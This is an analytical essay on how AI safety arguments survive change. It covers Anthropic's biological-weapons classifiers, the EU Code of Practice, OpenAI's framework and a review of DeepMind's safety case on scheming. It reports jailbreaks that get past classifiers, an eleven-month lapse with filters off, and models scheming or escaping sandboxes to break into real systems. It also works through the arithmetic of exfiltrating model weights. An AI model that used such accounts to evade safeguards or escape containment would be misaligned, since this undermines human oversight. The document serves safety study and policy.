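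A company that fine-tunes a model for each customer uses new data every time, so it would have to repeat the 22 runs for each customer. Choi and colleagues looked at 300 fine-tuned models on a public hub and found no training failure rates in the documentation, so buyers can't expect to find the figures elsewhere. It will usually be cheaper to make no claim in advance and test each model's refusals after training.

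## Anthropic's misuse classifiers: replacing a safeguard and keeping its safety argument

A classifier that screens a language model's conversations is a separate program, so a developer can replace it without retraining the model. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and it has since replaced them with new designs. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) presents the case for the original safeguards. Little of its reasoning depends on which classifier is running, but much of its evidence comes from tests of versions that Anthropic never deployed.

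AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections but could not rule it out, so it applied them as a precaution, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

### A threat that takes weeks

The policy called for ASL-3 protections on models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that such people would need a model's guidance for weeks or months and would ask it dozens of questions.

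Refusal training gives some protection, but people can often defeat it with a jailbreak, a prompting method that makes a model ignore its restrictions. A universal jailbreak works across the questions in a subject. Anthropic calls one "highly effective" if the answers also stay accurate and detailed. In 2025, attackers could find such jailbreaks online for most AI models.

The safety function is therefore to keep an attacker from getting sustained, reliable help, which does not require withholding every dangerous fact. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was not trying to stop non-universal jailbreaks, hide single facts that are commonly available, or provide perfect protection. It interpreted the policy as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that others might read it more strictly.

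The need for weeks of help is a validity condition. If a novice could extract a complete plan in an afternoon and carry it out alone, a jailbreak that worked for one day would be enough. Anthropic thought this scenario less likely and admitted that it had less assurance against it.

### The classifiers and the measures around them

To build the classifiers, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, uses that were relevant to the threat but might be legitimate, and clearly permissible uses. It calls this list a constitution, and the classifiers Constitutional Classifiers. It used the list to generate artificial conversations of each kind, then trained language models on them to recognise the harmful ones. The classifiers check both the user's messages and the model's answers in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons.

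No classifier catches everything, so Anthropic also looks for failures. More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards, when speed matters less. A bug bounty pays outside testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access credentials. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it adjusts or retrains the classifiers. It also manually vets and exempts some customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would block.

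### What the argument needs and what can vary

A product surface is a way to use a model, such as a website, a programming interface or a partner's cloud service. The table lists what has to be true for Anthropic's argument to hold.

| The argument needs | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Classifiers on every product surface | An attacker uses the unprotected route and needs no jailbreak |
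| Few highly effective universal jailbreaks | An attacker finds one online and uses it for weeks |
| Fast repair | A published jailbreak stays usable |
| Blocked answers when a classifier fails | A software fault removes the protection |
| Careful vetting of exempt users | An attacker obtains an exemption or steals an exempt customer's credentials |

The fourth requirement, which appears only in a footnote, concerns what happens when a classifier that checks answers stops working. The service can either return an error or let the answers through unchecked. Anthropic says it would treat a period of unchecked harmful answers as similar to, but worse than, a period in which a universal jailbreak is available. It does not explain why it would be worse, but presumably an attacker would need no skill and the answers would be as good as the model could make them.

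The classifier's version, size and type can all vary. Anthropic expected to keep improving the classifiers, and said it might add simple text-pattern filters or classifiers that read the model's internal signals. A plan Anthropic published in October 2024 had already described the monitoring system as a flowchart that engineers could extend with new models and steps.

These properties are incidental only within limits. A smaller classifier that missed many more attacks would make jailbreaks easier to find, so the second requirement would fail. Anthropic can therefore change the classifier without rewriting the argument, but it needs evidence that the new classifier is good enough.

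### Test results from earlier classifiers

The main evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. In the first study, 405 people were invited to attack an early version of the classifiers. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak that, on most questions, gave answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

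Anthropic then ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. Even after answering seven questions, each of them needed at least three more hours for the last one. They also had an automatic grader that rated how complete their answers were, and a real attacker probably wouldn't have one.

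On seven of the eight questions, the successful answers contained less detail on average than answers from a model without safeguards. But participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they might have extracted more detail if they had continued.

The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than the ones in these tests, and Anthropic set a lower target for false positives, which are harmless requests that a classifier blocks. Either difference could make a classifier easier to defeat, and Anthropic says there is "no guarantee" that the deployed system is as robust. The subject also changed, from chemical weapons in the challenge to biological weapons in deployment, and Anthropic warns that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others.

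Anthropic tried to bridge this gap by replaying recorded attacks from its bug bounty. An older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1 per cent of the attacks. The new one blocked 98.3 per cent, letting through about a quarter as many. In another automated test, the new system blocked 99.7 per cent of 10,000 variations on 25 biology questions.

These results answer the simplest worry, that a smaller classifier with a lower false-positive target would miss more of the same attacks. They do not show how long a person would need to defeat the new classifier, because people devised the recorded attacks against an early version, and an attacker facing the new one would look for weaknesses specific to it. Anthropic also does not say whether the new classifier was trained on similar attacks. If it was, its score would be inflated.

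Before the launch, Anthropic tested the newer ASL-3 classifiers directly in a bug bounty, where they guarded an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. This and other red-teaming revealed "a small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had found a remedy for each. These tests are the most relevant evidence for the deployed system, but Anthropic did not publish the number of testers or hours, so readers cannot compare the results with the 33-hour minimum from the public challenge.

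Anthropic ran a small trial to test how useful one of the jailbreaks was. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the internet-only group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With only eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against applying the result to other jailbreaks.

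The results support the method better than they support the deployed version. They show that classifiers trained in this way can take a skilled attacker tens of hours to get past, and that the new version handles known attacks at least as well as an old one. The claim that the new version would take a new attacker just as long is an extrapolation.

### Repair speed as a safety requirement

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This estimate is the closest thing in the argument to a numerical target.

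Suppose a new jailbreak of this kind appears every T days on average, and Anthropic takes R days to notice and repair it. If the jailbreaks do not overlap, one is available for a fraction R/T of the time. With a five-day repair, Anthropic can keep that fraction to one day in ten as long as new jailbreaks appear no more than once every 50 days. With a three-week repair, they could appear no more than once every 210 days. If Anthropic froze the classifier, it could not repair any jailbreak, so the first one published would work indefinitely, however strong the classifier had been at launch.

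The ability to change the classifier quickly therefore matters for safety. An owner who left the relief valve unchanged usually kept both its safety and the evidence for it. But people are trying to defeat the classifier, so leaving it unchanged can make it less safe. A rule like deVadoss's, which ends the approval after any change of configuration, would penalise the repairs that Anthropic's argument depends on.

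Anthropic tested how quickly it could repair the safeguard. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them into an older and a newer half. A language model generated many variations on the older attacks, and Anthropic trained a classifier on these. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days.

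The test probably overstates how well the method works, because both halves came from the same red-teaming data and attackers often reuse ideas. Anthropic says that retraining helps less against attacks unlike those in the training data. For attacks that expose a fundamental weakness, it allows weeks or months to develop a new defence. The repair also raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent, although Anthropic thinks it could reverse this by adding harmless biology to the training data.

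Fast repair also leaves little time for testing. Nobody can repeat a public challenge in two hours, so Anthropic has to release each repair after only automated tests and rely on the continuing bug bounty to catch what those tests miss. Each quick repair moves the deployed classifier further from the last version that people tested thoroughly.

### Monitored conditions and reviews

Anthropic recognised that its argument could stop being valid and listed the conditions it would monitor:

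| Condition | What Anthropic said it would check |
|---|---|
| Threat model | How long attackers need access to a model, how many there might be and how complex their task is |
| Presence of safeguards | An inventory of deployed models, to confirm that each surface still has classifiers, access controls, monitoring and rapid response |
| Consistency | Whether safeguards perform equally well on different surfaces |
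| Public jailbreaks | Findings from the bug bounty and threat intelligence |
| Access controls | Leaked credentials, especially those of exempt organisations |
| Topics covered | Advice from experts and patterns of use |
| Bug bounty | Whether jailbreaks are worth more than the bounty pays, and how many people are testing |

The last row shows that the validity conditions extend beyond the software. The size of the bug bounty is also relevant to safety, because if a black market offered more for a jailbreak, testers might sell their discoveries there, and Anthropic would learn of them later.

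If Anthropic learned of a change in these conditions that could materially weaken the argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The company would also reassess the whole argument at least once a year.

The officer had to review all the conditions before Anthropic deployed a novel model, put an existing model on a new surface, or offered a form of access, such as fine-tuning, that could make the safeguards harder to enforce. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless.

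Replacing a classifier was not on this list, which is consistent with an argument that allows the classifier's version to vary. But Anthropic did not publish an acceptance criterion for a replacement, so nobody outside the company can tell from the 98.3 per cent result what score would have stopped the release.

### Four classifier designs compared

The original approach was expensive. An early research version added 23 per cent to the computing cost of running the model and refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs from Anthropic:

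- Separate classifiers: one reads the user's message and another reads the answer without seeing the message.
- Exchange classifier: a single classifier reads the answer together with the message, which gives it more context.
- Two-stage cascade: a cheap classifier reads everything and passes about 10 per cent of traffic to a more accurate one.
- Probe and classifier: a probe, which is a simple formula applied to signals the guarded model already computes, reads everything. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

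Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table shows the amount of computation relative to the first design.

| Design | Vulnerabilities found | Test requests | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 requests | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
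|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and easy to measure. The newest design also refuses fewer ordinary requests than the first, though more than the two designs in between.

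The improvement in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the newest design were no harder to defeat than the oldest, a result at least this favourable would happen about one time in seven. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 requests. The same calculation for them gives about one in 22. Both calculations treat the requests as independent, but a tester sends many variations on one idea, so the true uncertainty is greater.

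The test conditions also changed. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking guides, and offered higher rewards for universal jailbreaks. The guarded model went from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Better-equipped testers should find more vulnerabilities, so the comparison may understate the improvement. Harder questions would have the opposite effect.

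A design can have universal jailbreaks even if testers in a bug bounty find none. No tester in the programme found one for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The newest design also ties the classifier to one model. The earlier classifiers took text as input, so in principle the same classifier could guard any model. A probe uses the internal signals of a specific model, and the published version was trained on Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic changes the guarded model, it will probably have to retrain and retest the probe. The model's version has therefore become a safety-relevant property of the classifier, much as the drug company's online analyser became an established condition once it controlled the blender.

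Anthropic has also changed what happens after a classifier detects a problem. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company sends flagged requests to Opus 5, which has less biological capability than Fable 5. The user may still get an answer, but a malicious user should get less help. This version of the safeguard depends on the second model staying weaker in biology, so upgrading that model could undermine the safeguard even if the classifier stays the same.

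### Eleven months without classifiers on one platform

While developing the classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, and concluded that even a perfect classifier is ineffective if engineers misconfigure it. Anthropic had such a configuration problem from the day it first deployed the safeguards.

Anthropic uses human feedback platforms, on which contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through these platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

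A software setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and also the logging, without which the later monitoring could not detect what the classifiers missed. The measures were supposed to compensate for one another's failures, but this one setting disabled several of them, as a shared fault can disable both channels of an aircraft's brakes. Vetting did not compensate either, because outside vendors chose the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

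The monitoring plan of May 2025 should have exposed this, because it included an inventory of surfaces and their safeguards. But Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, in February 2026. An inventory can reveal a missing safeguard only on the surfaces it lists. The 30-day rule did not help, because the period starts when Anthropic learns of a problem. Change control might not have caught it either, because the platforms had lacked classifiers from the start.

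After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent through the platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

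That conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that Sonnet 5 flagged the right conversations and that attackers need prolonged help. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. It corrected its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also noted.

In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic's own monitoring did not find the problem. According to The Next Web, the company learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

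### Which commitments remain

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with the access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. Under the policy, "specifics may change" as long as the measures remain at least as robust.

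| May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classifiers and supporting measures | Kept, with freedom to change the details |
| Reassessment of the argument at least once a year | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Investigation and correction within 30 days | Not mentioned in the policy's summary of planned safeguards |
| Review before new models, surfaces or forms of access | Not mentioned in that summary |
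| No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep risk acceptable | Company plans, separate from recommendations for the whole industry |

The policy refers readers to the May 2025 announcement for its ASL-3 protections, and that announcement mentions neither the 30-day rule nor the advance reviews. The missing entries do not prove that Anthropic has dropped either one, but anyone relying on these procedures would want the company to restate them.

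The last row shows a larger change. The earlier commitment comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The company now says it cannot follow its recommendations for the industry on its own, because if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies might set the pace of development.

The Risk Reports grew out of the May 2025 safeguards report, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls a "proto-Risk Report". Anthropic's published contents list shows that the February edition still had a section on the availability and repair of universal jailbreaks, so that part of the argument remained after the original classifiers were replaced. More frequent reports give the company more chances to correct mistakes, as it did in August, but they are still largely its own assessment. The trust that helps to govern Anthropic can request an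 external review, but did not request one for the August report.

Anthropic can also change the threshold at which stronger safeguards apply. In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to cover models that can substitute for scarce human experts, rather than models that could significantly help attackers. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts expert substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to harm. He also argues that companies should need much better reasons to rewrite a threshold when a decision depends on it. The classifier commitment for non-novel weapons does not depend on this threshold.

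That commitment specifies an outcome, but "at least as robust" is hard to check with a bug bounty because the testers, questions and rewards change between rounds. An automated tester would make the comparison easier. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built one and compared it with bug bounties held between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. If the company ran the same system against the May 2025 classifiers and each proposed replacement, it could measure whether the replacement was at least as robust.

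## The EU Code of Practice: fixed objectives and alternative measures

Anthropic chose for itself which conditions to monitor after releasing Claude Opus 4. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to write down such conditions for their most advanced models and report them to a regulator. They may also replace many of the Code's security measures with others that achieve the same objectives.

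The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code that companies could follow to show compliance. The experts' statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes the Code as voluntary. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the final rules for these models as ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. A company that adopts them is called a signatory.

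How much a signatory can vary depends on the subject:

| Subject | What is fixed | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a model from theft | A list of objectives | The measure, if it achieves the listed objective |
| Preventing harmful use | Remaining risk must be acceptable, and safeguards must withstand attack | The safeguards, for which the chapter gives only examples |
| Deciding which risks are acceptable | For the main risks, measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached | Where to set the levels |
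| Reporting to the regulator | Contents and deadlines | Little, though smaller companies can give less detail |

The drafters moved towards this arrangement over several months. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they reorganised the text into objectives, commitments and measures. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they dropped the performance indicators they had planned to attach and "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. This left companies with fewer detailed targets but required them to explain themselves more fully.

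### Replacing a security measure

Under Measure 6.1, a signatory names the attackers that its security must stop. These include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Appendix 4 pairs each security objective with a measure. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory that departs from a listed measure must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the alternative in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

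One objective is to prevent unauthorised copying of a model's weights to devices the company does not manage. The listed measure is to control access to every device that stores the weights and to raise an alert if someone copies them elsewhere. Suppose a company instead limits how fast data can leave the building where it keeps the weights. If the weights fill 1 terabyte and the limit is 1 megabit per second, copying all of them out would take about 93 days.

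The attackers in the Code can spend several months, so they could wait that long. They could also reduce the 16-bit weights to a 4-bit copy and send it out in about 23 days. A limit of 0.1 megabits per second would stretch this to about 230 days, but would leave room for only about 12,500 characters of text a second, too few for a busy chatbot whose answers use the same connection. The company would probably need to combine a looser limit with monitoring that detects a steady outward flow within days.

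The substitute also has different safety-relevant properties from the original. The limit has to apply to the building's total traffic, because ten machines with separate limits could send out ten parts of the file at once. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the company would have to control that route too. An engineer who later doubled the limit to speed up the service would halve the protection, even without changing the weights or the list of people allowed to use them.

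The Code does not require a company to get approval before using an alternative measure, whereas an airline that wants to use an alternative method of protecting its fuel tanks must wait for an FAA manager to approve it. The AI Office receives the company's justification when the model goes on the market, and the chapter sets no test that the alternative must pass first.

The wording of the objective determines how much choice a company has in practice. Many measures could prevent unauthorised access to a network, but it is harder to think of an alternative to training when the objective is to make staff aware of insider threats. A model is exempt from all the security objectives if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

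### Conditions that would end the justification

Under Measure 7.2, a company's report on a model must give a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including its safety margins. The company must also state the validity conditions of that justification, meaning the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

A company might argue, for example, that its model is safe because a classifier blocks nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. Its conditions could include a public jailbreak that the company cannot repair within a week, or a new product without the classifier. The Code leaves the choice of conditions to the company. A vague condition, such as "a significant change in the threat", would be hard for anyone else to check.

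Measure 7.6 covers what happens next. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

- one of the company's stated conditions has come about
- the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (what its setting lets it do) have changed materially, for instance through further training or new tools
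- its use, or the systems that contain it, have changed materially
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the original tests or risk assessment were materially inaccurate

Once the company learns of such grounds, it should complete the update within a reasonable time. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before putting the change on the market. This works like change control, except that the company doesn't need the regulator's approval.

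### A safeguard that weakens while the model stays the same

None of the five examples mentions a safeguard that has become less effective. Suppose attackers find a way round the classifier, so it blocks 60 per cent of known attacks instead of 98. The model's weights, tools and customers have not changed.

The general test covers this case if the justification relied on the classifier, because the company then has reasonable grounds to think that the justification no longer holds. The examples are not a complete list, so the case does not have to match one. The first example would also apply if the company had named such a failure among its conditions, and the fifth is broad enough to include a risk assessment that a new attack has made inaccurate.

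Measure 1.2 requires the company to carry out continuous assessment through tests, monitoring and incident reports, and to adjust its mitigations in response. It refers back to Measure 7.6 for the circumstances that require a full reassessment after release, so it adds no separate rule for weakened safeguards.

The drafters did consider this problem in Measure 1.3, which requires a company to review its overall safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate. One of the measure's examples is mitigations that have become "materially less effective". But that review covers the company's general procedures, not the report on the affected model. Adding the same words to Measure 7.6 would remove the doubt.

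The gap matters more for periodic updates. A company must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have stayed the same. A company whose classifier had stopped working could still read this as exempting it. Samwald and colleagues list vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", which counts against that reading. But they do not say whether this vulnerability is an affordance or one of the other risk sources.

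The duty to update a report, like Anthropic's 30-day rule, begins only when the company learns of a problem. It would not have exposed the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, though a regular check of every route to the model might have.

Deliberately weakening a safeguard is easier to classify. The Code's glossary treats versions with different safety mitigations as versions of the same model, so releasing a version with a weaker safeguard appears to be a deliberate change to that model, which requires an assessment first. A company might still argue that a classifier is separate software and that replacing it does not change the model.

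### The "similarly safe or safer" test

Appendix 2 has a lighter procedure for a model that resembles one the company already understands. If the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the company is exempt from independent outside evaluation, six-monthly updates and the duty to publish a summary of its report. The comparison is made separately for each risk and has three parts:

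1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant capability tests, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference, including in safety mitigations, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

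The company must add a safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error. This is stricter than OSHA's "replacement in kind", because a new model could match every item in a specification and still fail the third part.

The word "known" is the weak point, because a company that ran only capability tests might not know that a model had lost refusals, as some of Kadadekar's 4-bit copies had. To rely on the comparison, the company would need to test the mitigations as well.

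A reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment. A version that used the exemptions has not done so, so it seems a company cannot compare version 5 with version 4, version 4 with version 3 and so on. This should keep small losses of safety from building up over a chain of comparisons, as they could if Fibresolve's maker compared each update only with the last.

Models that were on the market before the chapter was published can serve as references even without a full assessment, as long as the company has enough information about them and no reasonable grounds to believe that their risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

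### The dispute over six-monthly reports

Industry objected to fixed reporting dates while the experts were still drafting. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that reports every six months were not based on risk and would divert safety engineers "towards producing redundant documentation". It proposed updates only after major shifts in a model's risk, and security requirements that specified outcomes instead of detailed methods. A later paper in the same register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, still criticized parts of the text as too complex and inflexible.

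The final chapter addresses some of these objections. The second draft had companies report every six months on whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them. The final version has companies carry out that review every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to. Reports on the most capable models are still due every six months, but now with exceptions. Companies can also substitute their own security measures.

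The drafters do not explain in the chapter why they chose six months. They come closest in the introductory recitals, where they call for continuous assessment and for regular updates as models' capabilities improve. They also accept part of industry's argument there by saying that companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

A full report on an unchanged model would mostly repeat the last one, as industry rightly says. But if updates are required only after a major shift in risk, somebody has to notice the shift, and companies have missed large ones. A short check every six months that each stated condition still held and each safeguard still worked would take less effort than a new report. It would also detect a failed classifier, which may go unnoticed under the present exemption.

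### OpenAI's version of the duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework it uses for the Code. It also serves as the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may fail. This closely follows Measure 7.2. Its version of Measure 7.6 is looser:

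| Situation | The Code | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Something has undermined the justification | Update the report within a reasonable time | Update "as appropriate" after a risk assessment |
| The company deliberately changes a model | Finish the assessment and the update before release | No deadline given |
| Six months have passed | Send an updated report, unless exempt | Decide whether to update |
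| The model is unchanged | Exempt if capabilities, propensities and/or affordances are the same | Exempt if capabilities have not "materially" changed |

These differences could affect whether a company has to report. Suppose further training makes a company's model more willing to deceive users but no more capable. The model's propensities have changed, so on the natural reading of the Code, the company must send the AI Office a new report at six months. Under OpenAI's wording, the unchanged capabilities would be enough to exempt it. OpenAI might still update the report under its general test, and its full framework may follow the Code more closely than the summary does.

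OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. A weakened safeguard could count as such a change, though the framework does not mention one. The word "may" also leaves OpenAI free to decide whether to run the tests.

The framework does not include the conditions OpenAI has set for any particular model. OpenAI describes levels of dangerous capability for three of the four main risks but does not say which safeguards each level requires. For the fourth, harmful manipulation, it calls its approach exploratory and describes no levels, although the Code requires at least one that the model has not reached. It also does not name the attackers its security is meant to stop or say whether it has replaced any Appendix 4 measures. The Code lets companies remove sensitive details from public summaries, so these omissions do not show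 that OpenAI has withheld anything from the AI Office.

A public framework can be more specific. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the safeguards a hypothetical developer would need at each level. Before releasing a model that could help novices make biological weapons, the developer would have to verify that thousands of hours of attacks could not produce a universal jailbreak. Anthropic, which has also signed the Code, published the conditions it would monitor for its biological-weapons classifiers, so outsiders can compare later events with them.

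### What a review of DeepMind's safety case found missing

Google, another signatory, has published an entire safety argument. In 2025, researchers at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness, or knowledge of itself and its surroundings. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for these abilities and concluded that it was not capable enough to cause severe harm in this way.

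Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument over three months. The six reviewers praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it. They also found that it lacked a definition of the system it covered, triggers for reassessment and measurable limits to its validity.

The first omission makes it hard to tell what counts as a change. Suppose Google gave Gemini a memory that lasted from one task to the next. If the safety case covers only the model's weights, nothing it covers has changed, but if it covers the whole system that employees use, the old tests may no longer apply. Barrett and colleagues could not tell which of these the safety case covered, or whether it included tools and the software that lets a model carry out long tasks.

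They drew their own diagram of a realistic system, with 11 components, including memory, access controls and human reviewers. DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model. The other components could give the model abilities it lacked by itself, and a test of the model alone would miss these. For example, the model might learn about its surroundings from instructions and stored memories, or combine actions that each looked harmless into a plan that no single check would catch.

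DeepMind's case also left the setting unclear. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. If managers extended access from DeepMind to the teams that maintain Search and Android, nobody could tell from the document whether they had gone beyond the approved use.

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for "immediate successors" within four months. This time limit is not tied to any measure of capability, and a model released in the third month could be much better at planning than the one DeepMind tested. The argument depends on the model lacking planning and situational awareness, but the reviewers noted that these abilities make a model more useful, so developers are working to improve them. The reviewers recommended reassessing the case after model updates, jumps in capability, changes in use and new information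 about threats. They also wanted the case to include the model version, setting and capability levels for which it was valid.

Without this information, an engineer cannot use Kelly and McDermid's method to trace a change, because nobody has written down the assumptions that the change might affect. Even a stated version may not help companies that build on someone else's model, because the supplier can update the model without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

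The review has limits. The reviewers worked from public documents and could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research. Some of the omissions would be easier to excuse in a research paper. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' bias. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field more than a failing particular to Google. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and could comment on a draft, but the published review does not include a reply.

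A report that followed the Code would fill most of these gaps. The company would have to state when its justification would fail, describe the versions in use and explain its assumptions about how others would build the model into their systems. It would also have to test the model with the kinds of tools the model was likely to have. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the market before the chapter was published, so it could become a reference model without a full assessment. The review probably wouldn't prevent this, because it casts doubt on the argument for the model's safety without showing that the risks are unacceptable.

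### Enforcement

The chapter contains no penalties of its own. Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties on providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply for those models.

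A regulator could fairly easily prove that a company missed a reporting deadline. Proving that the company should have reported a weakened safeguard would be harder, because the company decides which conditions to list and the regulator would have to establish that the change was "material". If the company used a substitute security measure, the regulator would have to show that the measure failed to achieve its objective, with no agreed test for judging it.

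## AI test environments in 2026: isolation that was assumed

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can do dangerous things such as breaking into computers. They often switch off some of its safeguards for these tests, because a classifier that blocked the attempt would hide what the model can do. The test is then safe only if the model cannot affect systems outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations.

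### OpenAI's inadequate barrier

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with agents working on other tasks. Some tasks needed extra software, so OpenAI connected the sandboxes to an internal service that supplied software packages. That service had its own internet connection for downloading them.

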